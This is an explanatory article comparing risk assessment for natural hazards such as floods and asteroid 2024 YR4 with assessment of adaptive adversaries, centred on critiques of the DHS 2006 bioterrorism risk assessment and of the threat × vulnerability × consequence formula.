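# Managing natural hazards and managing adversaries: why risk methods differ when the threat adapts

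## How is the risk of an asteroid strike or a flood calculated?

Risk assessment estimates what harm may occur, how probable it is and how bad it would be. Engineers use it to set the height of levees, insurers to price flood cover, and space agencies to decide which asteroids to observe with large telescopes. Most of its methods were developed for floods, earthquakes and machine failures, which do not react to the people studying them. Governments and companies have since applied the same methods to terrorists, hackers and, more recently, AI systems, which may well react. Risk analysts disagree about how much of the method still works for these threats. Their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing how the method works for hazards that do not react.

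Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, gave the definition of risk that the nuclear industry and much of engineering adopted. They separate a hazard, which is a source of danger, from the risk it poses to someone. The ocean is a hazard that poses a great risk to someone crossing it in a rowboat and a small risk to someone crossing it in a liner. An analyst states a risk by answering three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Each scenario gives a triplet of a description *s*, a probability *p* and a damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set of triplets, R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}. Critics of early reactor studies objected that such a list is never complete. Kaplan and Garrick replied by adding one more scenario called "other" and arguing openly about its probability.

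They also hold that probability measures a person's state of knowledge. Their example is a man in Los Angeles whose enemies had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have said it was perfectly safe to reach in, and anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed. The answers differ only because the man didn't know about the snake.

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) applies this definition by listing the possible sequences of events, giving each a probability and a consequence, and combining them into an estimate of risk.

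### A flood, worked through

The likelihood of a flood is fairly easy to estimate because people have measured rivers for a long time. Hydrologists take the highest flow in each year at a gauge, fit a probability distribution to those peaks, and use it to find the flow that has a 1% chance of being equalled or exceeded in any year. They call this the 100-year flood because its return period (the average gap between floods at least that large) is one divided by the annual probability, or 100 years. The name misleads people, and the US Geological Survey (USGS) points out in *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row* that a house in the 100-year floodplain has a 26% chance of flooding at least once during a 30-year mortgage (1 − 0.99³⁰). The estimate of the flood's size is also uncertain. For the Big Piney River in Missouri, USGS is 90% sure that the 100-year flood would reach between 20.6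 and 22.85 feet.

Engineers use event trees to calculate how likely a flood is to lead to damage. An event tree is a diagram that starts from one initiating event and branches at each later step, with a probability on every branch. American dam engineers follow the rules in the Bureau of Reclamation's *Event Trees* (2019). They multiply the probabilities along a path to get the chance of that sequence, and add across paths to get a total. The branches leaving any point must cover every possibility without overlap, so their probabilities sum to one. Each probability is also conditional on everything before it. For example, an engineer estimating whether erosion inside a dam will continue has to assume that it has already begun, however unlikely it was to begin.

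In a 100-year flood, a hypothetical town's levee has a 20% chance of breaching. If it breaches, the warning has a 25% chance of failing.

| What happens | Chance per year | Loss | Chance × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood, levee holds | 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008 | $5 million | $40,000 |
| Flood, breach, warning works | 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.0015 | $100 million | $150,000 |
| Flood, breach, warning fails | 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.0005 | $180 million | $90,000 |

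The last column adds up to $280,000 a year, the expected loss. (A real study would divide the river's floods into many sizes, each with its own chance of a breach.)

Kaplan and Garrick distrust this number. In most years the town will lose nothing, and then one year it will lose $5 million, $100 million or $180 million, but it will never lose $280,000 in a year. Multiplying probability by damage also equates a rare catastrophe with a frequent nuisance. They prefer to describe risk as "probability and consequence" and to keep the whole curve of the chance of exceeding each level of damage.

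Still, a town can use expected loss to compare a defence's benefit with its price. Suppose a stronger levee halves the chance of a breach, from 20% to 10%. The expected loss falls by $115,000 a year, to $165,000. The 0.01 probability at the root of the tree stays the same, because the levee does not affect the rain upstream. When the tree starts with an adversary's action instead, this probability is the one in dispute.

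### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Hydrologists estimate the probability of a flood by counting how often floods have occurred. A particular asteroid makes a particular pass only once, so its impact probability measures only astronomers' current uncertainty about its orbit.

The ATLAS survey telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, and automated systems soon flagged a possible collision with Earth on 22 December 2032. The European Space Agency (ESA), in *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025), put its width at 40 to 90 metres, large enough to severely damage a local region. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) describes the observing campaign. By the end of January the estimated chance of impact had passed 1%, and 2024 YR4 had become the first asteroid in two decades to rate above 2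 on the Torino scale, which ranks impact hazards from 0 to 10. Moonlight then stopped observations for about a week. On 18 February the chance stood at 3.1%, the highest NASA had recorded for an object of that size or larger, according to NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025). Measurements from the largest ground telescopes lowered it to 1.5% a day later, then to 0.28% and 0.004%, and further measurements ruled out an Earth impact in 2032.

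The asteroid stayed on the same orbit throughout. A few weeks of observations fit many slightly different orbits, which by 2032 spread into a long, thin strip of possible positions. The impact probability is roughly the share of that strip that hits Earth, weighted by how well each orbit fits the observations. New observations shorten the strip. While Earth is still inside it, Earth takes up a larger share and the probability rises. Once the strip no longer includes Earth, the probability drops sharply. The astronomer Richard Binzel, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *The riskiest asteroid ever is no longer a threat*, said that the true probability is zero or one, and "any number in between is just the space of your uncertainty".

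After asteroid 2024 YR4 was no longer a danger to Earth, it could still have hit the Moon on the same date in 2032. Webb space telescope observations in May 2025 raised the probability of a lunar impact from 3.8% to 4.3%. Wiegert and colleagues (2025), in *The Potential Danger to Satellites due to Ejecta*, roughly reproduced the 4.3% figure with their own simulations. de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026), in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, give the positions behind the calculation, measured along a single line. The best estimate of the asteroid's position was −269,000 km, with a standard deviation of 23,000 km, and a lunar impact required a position between −260,500 and −257,870 km. A bell curve with that mean and standard deviation has about 4% of its area in that range, so the probability of impact was about 4%.

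Webb detected the asteroid again on 18 and 26 February 2026, when it was the faintest near-Earth object anyone had detected. The new estimate was −280,610 ± 720 km, about 28 standard deviations from the impact band, and the asteroid will miss the Moon's centre by about 22,900 km. It was only half a standard deviation from its predicted position, so the earlier forecast was good, even though the 4.3% chance of impact calculated from it fell to zero.

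Geometry explains why the chance of impact rose before it fell. If the best estimate had always been at its final value, about 21,400 km from the middle of the impact band, and only the uncertainty had shrunk, the chance of impact would have been 1.0% at a standard deviation of 100,000 km, 1.9% at 50,000 km, 3.0% at 21,400 km, 1.1% at 10,000 km and 0.003% at 5,000 km. For a narrow target at distance *d*, the chance is proportional to (1/σ)·exp(−d²/2σ²), where σ is the standard deviation, and it peaks when σ equals *d*. So an asteroid that is going to miss can look steadily more dangerous until the uncertainty in its position shrinks to about the size of the miss.

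### What the arithmetic takes for granted

Both calculations lean on four assumptions, which are easy to overlook because for rivers and rocks they are so plainly reasonable.

Defences do not change how often the hazard occurs. If the town raises its levee, the probability of the flood is still 0.01. Assessing the hazard does not change it either. NASA published every revision of its figure for 2024 YR4 without affecting the asteroid's orbit. The hazard also does not depend on where or when defences are weak. Floodwater does break through the weakest stretch of a levee, but a storm is no more likely to arrive when the pumps are out of order, or to hit a town because its wall is lower than its neighbour's. An engineer can therefore estimate the chance of the flood without knowing anything about the state of the levee.

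The fourth assumption is that past data or physics describe the process. The prediction for 2024 YR4 relies almost entirely on physics. De Wit and colleagues found that the faint push an asteroid gets from re-radiating the Sun's heat widened the uncertainty in their prediction by 5%. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) attributes the maturity of natural-hazard analysis to large historical datasets, a partial understanding of the physics and decades of validation, and finds that terrorism analysis falls short on all three.

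This last assumption is the weakest, even for natural hazards. USGS warns that paving, new reservoirs and long-term climate patterns all change the size of the 100-year flood, so a record from 1950 may no longer describe the river as it is now. This is a real problem for flood maps, but a milder one than an opponent would pose, because the changes don't tend to occur wherever the defender has left something exposed.

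### Disasters without a precedent

The Sacramento–San Joaquin Delta, inland from San Francisco, contains farmed islands, some as much as 25 feet below sea level, behind more than 1,300 miles of fragile levees. Water diverted from the Delta supplies about 25 million people. Levee failures have flooded its islands 158 times since 1900, so there is a decent record of ordinary failures. But when the state studied the levees, no damaging earthquake had struck them in their present form. A large earthquake could breach many levees at once and draw in salt water from the bay, which would shut off the water supply.

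In *Delta Risk Management Strategy* (2009), the California Department of Water Resources estimated the Delta's flood risk by combining separate models of earthquakes, levee strength, repair, water quality and economic loss. It found a 40% chance that a major earthquake would flood 27 or more islands at the same time between 2005 and 2030. Flooding even 20 islands could interrupt freshwater exports for about a year and a half, and the department estimated that a major earthquake would cost $15 billion or more. Some evidence supports each step in this sequence, but nobody has observed the whole sequence. The National Research Council, which uses the Delta as its example of a natural hazard that is hard to assess, cautions that in cascades like this a minor change in the assumed conditions can shift the estimated risk by orders of magnitude.

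The Council compares the problem to terrorism analysis, and the comparison is fair in that both lack a record to estimate from. But the fault under the Bay Area is not an adversary that could time an earthquake for a dry season, when the salt would travel furthest. Scarce data and a reacting opponent are separate difficulties, and the Delta has only the first. More seismology and better levee surveys would improve the estimate, and publishing it would not make it less accurate.

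### When people adapt and the river does not

Although a natural hazard does not adapt to defenses, people do. They build behind new levees, which is known as the levee effect. *A Flood of Construction* (Georgic and Klaiber, 2022) compared American areas that gained levees with areas that did not, and found that a new levee raised the rate of residential development by more than 50%. The effect lasted for decades but faded. *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2023) matched thousands of levee systems to about 70 years of land-use data. Urban growth accelerated more in the protected floodplains than in their surroundings, although regulation seems to have gradually reversed the pattern.

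In the invented town, the stronger levee cut the expected loss from $280,000 to $165,000 a year. If the town then doubles the property behind the levee, both breach losses double and the expected loss rises to $285,000 a year, slightly more than before the levee was strengthened. This doesn't prove that the stronger levee was a mistake, because the new houses have value to the people living in them. A similar effect appears in a real levee district on the Mississippi. UC Davis' *Behind the Levee* reports an estimate that the Sny Island levees prevent about $51 million of flood damage a year, yet leave up to a third of the homes behind them at higher risk than they would face with no levee, because a failure is so destructive.

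Expected levees and official flood maps affect where people live and build, as do levees already built. *Time Consistent Infrastructure Investments* (Ouazad and Kahn, 2025) simulates a government that cannot commit to limiting future levees. Three to four times as many people move into the floodplain as a result, because they expect the government to protect them once they are there. The paper's historical evidence is mixed. After the American levee programme of 1936, population density behind the levees rose or fell depending on which comparison was used. Georgina Sanchez, a researcher at NC State, describes how builders respond to the risk assessment itself. Rules on insurance and construction stop at the boundary on the official flood map, so builders cluster just outside it, where floodwater can still reach.

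So the second assumption can fail even for floods, though only in the part of the calculation that depends on people's behaviour. An analyst can correct most of the error by using measured rates of building to make the losses in the tree depend on the levee. This works because homeowners are not trying to increase the losses, and their behaviour changes slowly enough to measure.

### Three kinds of threat

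The repair is harder when the source of harm adapts. An indifferent hazard, such as an asteroid or an earthquake, behaves the same whatever the defences and whatever anyone knows about it. An adaptive threat changes in response to defences, even without intention. For example, an antibiotic kills the susceptible bacteria, and the resistant ones multiply. An intelligent adversary also gathers information, which might include the risk assessment itself, and chooses actions to reach its goals, so it can break all four assumptions at once.

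Suppose the invented town faced a saboteur with explosives instead of a river. The stronger levee might deter the saboteur completely, which would make it worth more than $115,000 a year. Or it might send the saboteur to the next town downstream, which would then bear part of the loss the first town avoided. The event tree gives the same result in both cases because it holds the number at its root fixed.

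## What happened when the United States assessed bioterrorism this way?

In 2001 someone mailed anthrax to American news offices and two senators, and five people died. In April 2004 President George W. Bush issued Homeland Security Presidential Directive 10, which ordered the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess the threat of biological weapons every two years. The government wanted the results to guide its spending on biodefence.

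DHS finished its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment in 2006. Its contractor, the Battelle Memorial Institute in Ohio, borrowed the method from safety studies of nuclear power stations. In slides that DHS (2008) later published, Richard Denning of Battelle told outside reviewers that the move from reactor accidents to bioterrorism was "in general straightforward". But Norman Rasmussen, who led the first big reactor study in the 1970s, had cautioned in 1976 that the study assumed failures were random, and that this assumption "is surely not valid" for deliberate human action (quoted by the National Research Council).

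### Seventeen stages

The assessment is classified. Much of what is public about it comes from *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006*, a chapter of the National Research Council's 2008 review. The assessment covered 28 biological agents. Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008), in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, count 27 natural pathogens and one strain of anthrax engineered to resist several drugs.

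The event tree has 17 stages. It begins with how often a terrorist group tries to attack, then branches into eight kinds of target, including food, water, letters and large buildings, and then into the 28 agents. Later stages follow the group as it acquires, produces and transports the agent. Twelve stages are choices that terrorists make, and the other five are chances for the authorities to stop or detect them. Together, the stages allow about a billion paths, though many end early, for instance because the group fails to make the agent. Battelle therefore solved a separate tree for each agent. One had 1,184 scenarios and the largest had 192,928.

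A group of experts agreed on an average probability for every branch, including the branches that stood for decisions, usually with a range around it. A computer drew 500 sets of probabilities from those ranges and estimated the deaths for each set. The main product was a chart that ranked the 28 agents by expected deaths. The calculation therefore treated a terrorist's choice of anthrax the way a flood study treats a levee breach. The experts gave three agents about 80% of the total chance of selection, which may have determined much of the ranking, but the executive summary left this out.

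### The terrorist's choice as an input

DHS had asked the National Research Council to review the method, and the Council's committee objected most strongly to the probabilities on terrorists' decisions. The committee concluded that, for problems this complex, the chance of terrorists making a particular choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". In the 2006 tree, experts supplied these probabilities at the start, and nothing the model calculated could change them. The committee gave the example of a scientific discovery that completely changed the estimate of how well an agent works. The model would then predict a different number of deaths but still use the same probability of terrorists choosing that agent.

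A hypothetical case shows why this matters for spending. In it, terrorists will use one of two agents. Agent A would kill 10,000 people and agent B 6,000, and experts put the chance of A at 70%, so the expected toll of an attack is 8,800. The government then stockpiles a vaccine that cuts the deaths from A to 1,000. If the probabilities stay the same, the expected toll falls to 2,500. But terrorists who have heard about the vaccine would use B and kill 6,000. The committee wanted DHS to calculate terrorists' choices from their aims, and proposed three models for doing so alongside event trees.

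In response to a draft of the review, DHS (2008) said that the intelligence analysts who supplied the probabilities had already considered terrorists' objectives and the likely consequences of their choices. According to DHS, committee member Stephen Pollock had said at a 2007 meeting that an analyst could well do this. DHS's response is a fair answer to the charge that the assessment ignored how terrorists think. It doesn't help much with the vaccine, because the analysts had judged terrorists' choices against existing defences. A full tree for one agent needs at least 5,448 distinct probabilities, and analysts would have to estimate many of them again each time DHS considered a new defence.

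DHS's criticism of the alternatives was more convincing. Two of the proposed models assume that terrorists choose whichever attack does the most damage. DHS pointed out that even the US government, after a decade of modelling, can't always predict which attack that would be.

The committee's chair and four other members (Parnell and colleagues) also argued, less convincingly, that experts using the method before 11 September 2001 would have multiplied several small probabilities together and dismissed the attack as an insignificant risk. But almost any particular disaster, including a particular earthquake, looks improbable beforehand, and the fact that it then happens does not by itself show that the small probability was a mistake.

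### A wrong formula and some disputed ones

The committee also found mathematical errors, most clearly in the stage that allowed for repeated attacks. Suppose that after one successful attack each further attempt succeeds with probability λ, and that the first failure ends the series. The chance of exactly *n* further successes is λⁿ(1 − λ), so the average total number of successful attacks is 1 + λ/(1 − λ), or 1/(1 − λ). The 2006 report had 1 + λ/(1 + λ)² instead. The committee noticed that when λ is 1, so that every attempt succeeds, this formula gives 1.25 attacks when the answer should be infinite. Battelle then offered 1 + λ/(1 − λ)², which gives too high an average.

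| Chance that each further attack succeeds | Correct average number of attacks | 2006 formula | Battelle's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.22 | 3 |
| 90% | 10 | 1.25 | 91 |

The committee argued from the 90% case that the errors reached an order of magnitude, though it had chosen 90% only as an illustration. DHS admitted the mistake in the formula, but estimated its real effect at a factor of a half and said it did not change the published results. The mistake altered only the frequency of attacks, and the results showed only each agent's share of the total risk. This argument holds if the error multiplied every agent's risk by the same amount. The committee also doubted that the stage was worth correcting, because the country would react so strongly to one successful attack that all the probabilities in the tree would need estimating again.

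The National Research Council also objected to how DHS reported its results. DHS had "normalised" them, dividing each agent's expected deaths by the total for all 28, and had not published the total. The Council pointed out that if the United States invented a cheap alarm for biological agents, taught people to shelter when it sounded, and so cut the expected deaths from every agent to a third, no number in the assessment would change. Outsiders also couldn't reproduce any of the results. DHS replied that its customers in the White House had asked for relative risk, that its report explained the procedure, and that it could easily remove the normalisation. Even if all of this is true, a government can't tell from a list of shares whether biodefence deserves more money or less.

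DHS had the better argument about whether to use ranges for the probabilities. The committee showed that the ranges made no difference to the overall distribution of deaths. If an expert thinks a branch is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 30%, the chance of taking that branch is 20%, the same as if the expert had said 20%. So the committee recommended asking experts for single figures, which would make the model faster and easier to explain. DHS said that solving the tree took only minutes. It wanted the ranges because they showed leaders how uncertain the results were, and without them a leader might take a ranking from 1 to 28 as sound.

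DHS and the committee also disagreed about what the committee had reviewed. The committee said that the model of how disease spreads, which moves people between categories such as susceptible, exposed, infected and recovered, was more detailed than the data on any listed pathogen could support. DHS answered that in 2006 it had used this kind of model for only the six contagious agents, and that the committee had confused the 2006 work with plans for 2008. It added that its figures for infectious diseases came from more than 2,800 articles, though a large literature does not guarantee good data on deliberate releases, which are very rare. Still, the committee's criticism seems to fit the 2008 plans better than the 2006 assessment.

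### Advice not to use it

The National Research Council advised DHS not to base decisions on the assessment until it had corrected these deficiencies. DHS was surprised, since the same committee had called the method "adequate but incomplete" in its interim report. The committee explained that it had received the full 2006 assessment only after writing the interim report. DHS said its security records showed that copies went to the chair and another member in October 2006, before the interim report came out.

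DHS still accepted much of the review. It said most of the conclusions were technically supported, that it had already acted on several in its 2008 assessment, and that it planned to explore other models of terrorists' behaviour. It refused to discard the 2006 results, saying that a simpler scoring method it had run in parallel agreed with 75% to 80% of the priorities. This agreement gives some reassurance about the arithmetic, but two methods can agree because they share assumptions about terrorists.

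DHS objected most to the apparent rejection of event trees. The draft had called probabilistic risk assessment, as DHS used it, "the wrong framework" for risks that depend on an intelligent adversary. DHS commissioned two risk analysts, Detlof von Winterfeldt and Barry Ezell, to poll seven outside experts. In the letter that DHS attached to its reply, they report that five agreed that event trees are useful for terrorism. One of the five was John Garrick, co-author of the definition of risk as scenarios, probabilities and consequences. The other two experts, Vicki Bier and Yacov Haimes, had reservations about relying only on event trees and wanted to add other methods. Von Winterfeldt and Ezell argued that attack probabilities make sense if analysts tie them to current defences and revise them when the defences change.

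The poll shows that the committee's draft had gone further than many specialists would. It is weak evidence about the 2006 assessment, because the experts answered about event trees in general and did not necessarily know how DHS had used them. By the time the review was published, the two sides were closer than the tone of their documents suggests, and the review was milder than the draft in places. The draft had said that the assessment "does not consider intelligent adversaries". The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* instead says that it "does not properly model" them, and recommends new models "in addition to using event trees".

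### The 2010 review

Congress had meanwhile asked for a review of risk analysis across the whole department. A second committee examined six DHS models and processes, including the bioterrorism assessment. In 2010 the National Research Council reported that the department's models for floods, earthquakes and hurricanes were near the state of the art. It found that none of the other methods were adequate yet to support decisions, because nobody had tested whether they were valid or reliable.

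The natural-hazard models received this verdict even though they are not especially precise. The National Research Council says that an uncertainty of a factor of three to ten is common even in a mature assessment. But analysts know roughly how large their errors are, and they often check predictions against what later happened. The security models tended to produce results that were more precise than their accuracy justified. In one example with invented data, improvements in downtown Chicago raised a security index from 52.48 to 68.78, and DHS staff called this a 31.06% decrease in vulnerability. The committee could not work out what had fallen by 31.06%. It noted that if the scores were accurate only to within 20%, the true values could be 63 before the improvements and 55 after them.

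DHS described risk in terms of threat (the chance of an attack), vulnerability (the chance that it succeeds if tried) and consequence (the loss if it succeeds). The committee's most useful contribution was to separate the general idea that risk is some function of the three, R = f(T, V, C), from the special case in which analysts multiply them, R = T × V × C. DHS had conflated the two, and the committee objected only to the second. Multiplying often works for floods, because a weak levee does not make the river more likely to rise.

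Multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence can misstate the risk from an adversary. Suppose guards at a chemical plant leave a gate unlocked one night in ten, and an attack succeeds only if the gate is unlocked. The average vulnerability is 0.1. If the chance of an attack is 2% a year and a successful one costs $500 million, the expected loss is 0.02 × 0.1 × $500 million, or $1 million a year. This is correct for an attacker who picks a night at random. A saboteur who watches the gate will attack only when it is unlocked, which raises the expected loss to $10 million a year. An analyst could correct for this by using the vulnerability on the nights when attacks occur, but securing the gate may also change the chance of an attack. The committee accepted that conditional probabilities can capture some of this dependence, but held that a simple product cannot represent the feedback.

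The National Research Council did not declare the alternatives ready. It noted that models based on game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on other people's decisions, did not yet work on problems of realistic size and that their assumptions were open to question. It advised against combining the risks of terrorism and natural disasters into a single figure. DHS told the council's committee that it was addressing most of the 2008 recommendations for the bioterrorism assessment. The committee considered the changes incremental and said the model still required far more expert estimates than existing knowledge of bioterrorism could support.

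### How would anyone check the answer?

Better models of terrorists would still be hard to test. In 2009 the Pentagon asked JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, whether models could anticipate terrorist attacks on the scale of 11 September or worse. JASON's *Rare Events* (2009) says that nobody can validate a predictive model of a rare event that has never occurred, and that "unvalidated models cannot be relied upon". JASON added that the causes lie mostly in human behaviour, and that human adversaries, unlike physical disasters, will adapt to the plans made against them. It thought it misguided to relax the usual scientific standards on grounds of urgency, as some people had proposed, because the threat would last a long time and careful research would progress only in small steps.

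The warning applies to the Council's preferred models as much as to the event tree. People who build a model to calculate a terrorist's best attack have no more past bioterrorist catastrophes to draw on than a panel of experts does. But the model's assumptions about the terrorist are explicit, so critics can change them and see how the results change.

JASON did recommend modeling smaller, testable pieces of the problem, much as engineers can test a levee's strength without waiting for an earthquake. Aftergood (2009), in *JASON Cautions on Predicting Terrorist Events*, notes another option the group raised, which is to model smaller, more frequent events and assume that the rare ones are related to them. Scientists often estimate the chance of great earthquakes this way. Whether the method works for terrorism depends on whether the people behind a catastrophic attack resemble the people behind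 ordinary ones.

### Later assessments

DHS continued and widened the programme. A 2007 directive called for a combined assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, updated at least every two years. The 2008 bioterrorism assessment added several elements, including indirect economic losses and damage to agriculture, but Parnell and colleagues said none of the changes would alter the committee's judgement.

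Planners made limited use of the results. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012) that DHS had used the assessments to directly inform only 2 of 12 plans for responding to an attack. In those two cases, planners considered the assessments more accurate than the department's earlier assumptions. GAO reported that more than 20 assessments had cost at least $70 million since 2004.

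By then DHS was making two types of assessment. GAO explained in 2011 that the terrorism risk assessments compare many agents by threat, vulnerability and consequence, as the 2006 assessment had tried to do. For a material threat assessment, DHS assumes a plausible and severe attack with a given agent or class of agents and estimates how many people it might expose. GAO records that the homeland security and health departments signed a joint plan for material threat assessments in late 2012. Analysts can estimate the exposure from an assumed attack without deciding how likely terrorists are to carry it out, but they still need that probability to rank the agents by risk.

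## Why can attack probabilities mislead even well-informed experts?

The quarrel over the 2006 bioterrorism assessment raised the more general question of whether a probability can usefully describe what a thinking opponent will do. Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt, who had polled outside experts for DHS, and three co-authors defended this use of probability at length in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010). They share Kaplan and Garrick's view that a probability measures what someone knows. An engineer's figure for a levee breach depends on the latest soil survey, just as an intelligence analyst's figure for an attack depends on the current defences and on reports about terrorists' aims and skills. For example, equipment that protects airliners from shoulder-fired missiles might deter terrorists from using those missiles, so the analyst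 should lower the probability of such an attack. Ezell and his co-authors see "no fundamental difference" between this and the conditional probabilities in a flood study.

They admit that absolute probabilities are very hard to get from experts, but think comparisons are easier. An expert who can't say how likely a nuclear attack is in the next ten years may still be able to say whether a bomb that scatters radioactive material from a hospital is more likely than an improvised nuclear weapon, because the nuclear weapon is much harder to build.

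Their other argument is that numbers are clearer than words. In March 1951 an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that produced the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him what odds this meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was jolted, having taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had meant when they agreed to the wording, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%.

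If the board members had used numbers, they would have noticed this disagreement before the estimate went out, but they still would not have known who was right. Kent also thought numbers had a limit, and he wanted analysts to reserve the bare word "possible" for important events whose odds they could not estimate, often because the other side was hiding its plans. In Yugoslavia's case, he noted that the Soviets might not have made up their minds yet.

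Similarly, Ezell and colleagues concede that it is next to impossible to tell whether terrorists have noticed a new defence, or how far they have changed their plans because of it. So they suggest showing leaders the revised probabilities alongside the old ones. Most criticism of their position is about this step.

### The product formula

Ezell and colleagues write threat × vulnerability × consequence as

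Risk = P(A) × P(S | A) × C

where P(S | A) is the probability that an attack succeeds given that it occurs. The National Research Council thinks the formula's earliest use may have been in forecasting floods on the Thames in the nineteenth century. FEMA's *Definition of Risk*, a training page from the US emergency management agency, calls the product a widely used approach. American standards for water utilities rest on it too, according to *Empirical Risk Analysis Methodology for Adversarial Threats against Critical Infrastructure*, which concludes that utilities cannot meet those standards because nobody can tell them who the attacker is or what the attacker wants.

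The risk analyst Tony Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objected that the formula ignores correlations between its three terms. Suppose the guards at one chemical plant leave the gate unlocked one night in ten, so its average vulnerability is 0.1. An otherwise identical plant has a lock that a saboteur can break in 30% of attempts on any night. The formula makes the second plant three times as risky. But a saboteur who watches the first plant's gate can wait for an unlocked night and succeed every time, so the first plant is actually at greater risk.

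Cox also objected that risks calculated this way cannot simply be added together. If either of two power lines can supply a city, losing one does little harm, so each line gets a low score. The sum of the scores is also low, even though a group that cut both lines would black out the city. A government also cannot use the scores to decide where to spend, because they don't measure how much risk the spending would remove. Suppose $1 million of fencing would cut a $10 million risk by 5%, or halve a $4 million risk somewhere else. The fencing should go to the smaller risk, where it would remove $2 million of risk instead of $500,000.

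The National Research Council cited Cox's examples as evidence that such formulas can lead to nonsensical advice. Some of this criticism also applies to natural hazards, since storms bring down power lines and a flood agency can waste money on its highest-scoring town. Cox's later work with Gerald Brown, of the Naval Postgraduate School in California, focuses on problems that appear only when the source of harm can think.

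### Rankings that change the attack

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, begin with an attacker who has read an assessment in which experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker skips the top two, because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they may be too hard, and carries out the third. The attack that the experts thought most likely therefore has no chance of happening. The estimate is self-defeating, and better experts would not help, because the attacker would choose the third attack in any ranking.

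An estimate can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose the attacker has no idea which attack would work, and so tries the one the defender's assessment ranks as most likely to succeed. The attack the experts ranked first then happens, and their prediction would have been just as accurate if they had ranked the attacks at random.

The experts might publish the same ranking from the same evidence in both cases, and whether it turns out to be right depends on how the attacker uses it. These attackers are artificial, and a real one would probably use an assessment less mechanically. Both examples also require the attacker to see the ranking, so a defender could avoid these problems by keeping it secret, but that would not help with the rest of Brown and Cox's examples.

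### How long will the attacker wait?

In the formula, the condition "given that it occurs" depends on a decision by the attacker. Suppose an attack's chance of success varies from day to day, perhaps with the guards' rota, and the attacker strikes on the first day when that chance is at least *p*. Brown and Cox point out that patient attackers set *p* high, so they wait longer and succeed more often.

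For example, suppose each day's chance of success is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100%, and the attacker can see it. On average the attack comes on day 1/(1 − *p*), and its average chance of success is (1 + *p*)/2.

| Lowest chance the attacker accepts | Average day of attack | Average chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 50% |
| 50% | 2 | 75% |
| 90% | 10 | 95% |
| 99% | 100 | 99.5% |

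The defences are the same in every row. Inspectors who test them on random days will measure a vulnerability of 50%. That figure is correct for an attacker in a hurry but far too low for one who can wait three months.

Waiting is risky for the attacker because it gives the police longer to find the plot. It also suits only some attackers. Someone who could try again every day would succeed most often by never waiting. So an analyst needs to know something about the attacker's situation before assigning a definite value to the target's vulnerability.

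### An attacker who can find things out

In Brown and Cox's next example, the attacker has not seen the defender's assessment and doesn't react to defences either. The attacker has the resources for only one of two plans. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance, and both sides know this. A successful attack would kill 1 million people. The defender can afford to cut the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or from both plans to 200,000 each. The attacker cares only about succeeding, and these defences limit the deaths without changing the chance of success.

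A conventional analysis predicts that the attacker will choose B. Defending B heavily would then result in an expected 0.6 × 100,000, or 60,000, deaths, compared with 120,000 if the defender splits the money. On this analysis, the defender should put everything into B.

Now suppose the attacker can discover in advance, perhaps through a rehearsal, whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, in which case the attacker uses B and succeeds. Otherwise the attacker uses A, which works 30% of the time, so the probability of a successful attack by A is 0.4 × 0.3, or 12%. Without any defence, the expected toll is 720,000 lives. Heavy defence of B reduces it to 0.6 × 100,000 + 0.12 × 1,000,000, or 180,000, which saves 540,000 lives. Splitting the money reduces it to 0.72 × 200,000, or 144,000, which saves 576,000. The split defence now saves 36,000 more lives than heavy defence of B.

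In another version, the attacker can investigate both plans and prefers A if both would work. The attacker then uses A with probability 30%, uses B with probability 42% (0.7 × 0.6), and calls off the attack in the remaining 28% of cases.

| What the attacker can find out | Deaths with no defence | A defended heavily | B defended heavily | Money split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 600,000 | 600,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
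| Whether B will work | 720,000 | 612,000 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan will work | 720,000 | 450,000 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

The defender's experts have assessed the plans correctly, and B has a 60% chance of working, as far as anyone can tell beforehand. But when they predict that the attacker will choose B, they don't account for the fact that the attacker will act on the result of the rehearsal.

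An attacker who can investigate both plans is the least likely to attack, because only this attacker might give up. The chance of an attempt falls to 72%, but every attempt succeeds, so the expected toll without a defense is 720,000, compared with 600,000 when the attacker can find out nothing. Brown and Cox's claim that the defender faces the lowest risk from the attacker who can investigate both plans is therefore true only of the chance of an attempt.

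The attacker's research does not always affect the choice of target. If it could only refine the estimate for B to either 40% or 80%, and the estimate for A to either 25% or 35%, B would always be the better choice. The conventional prediction would then be correct, and it would be right to defend B heavily.

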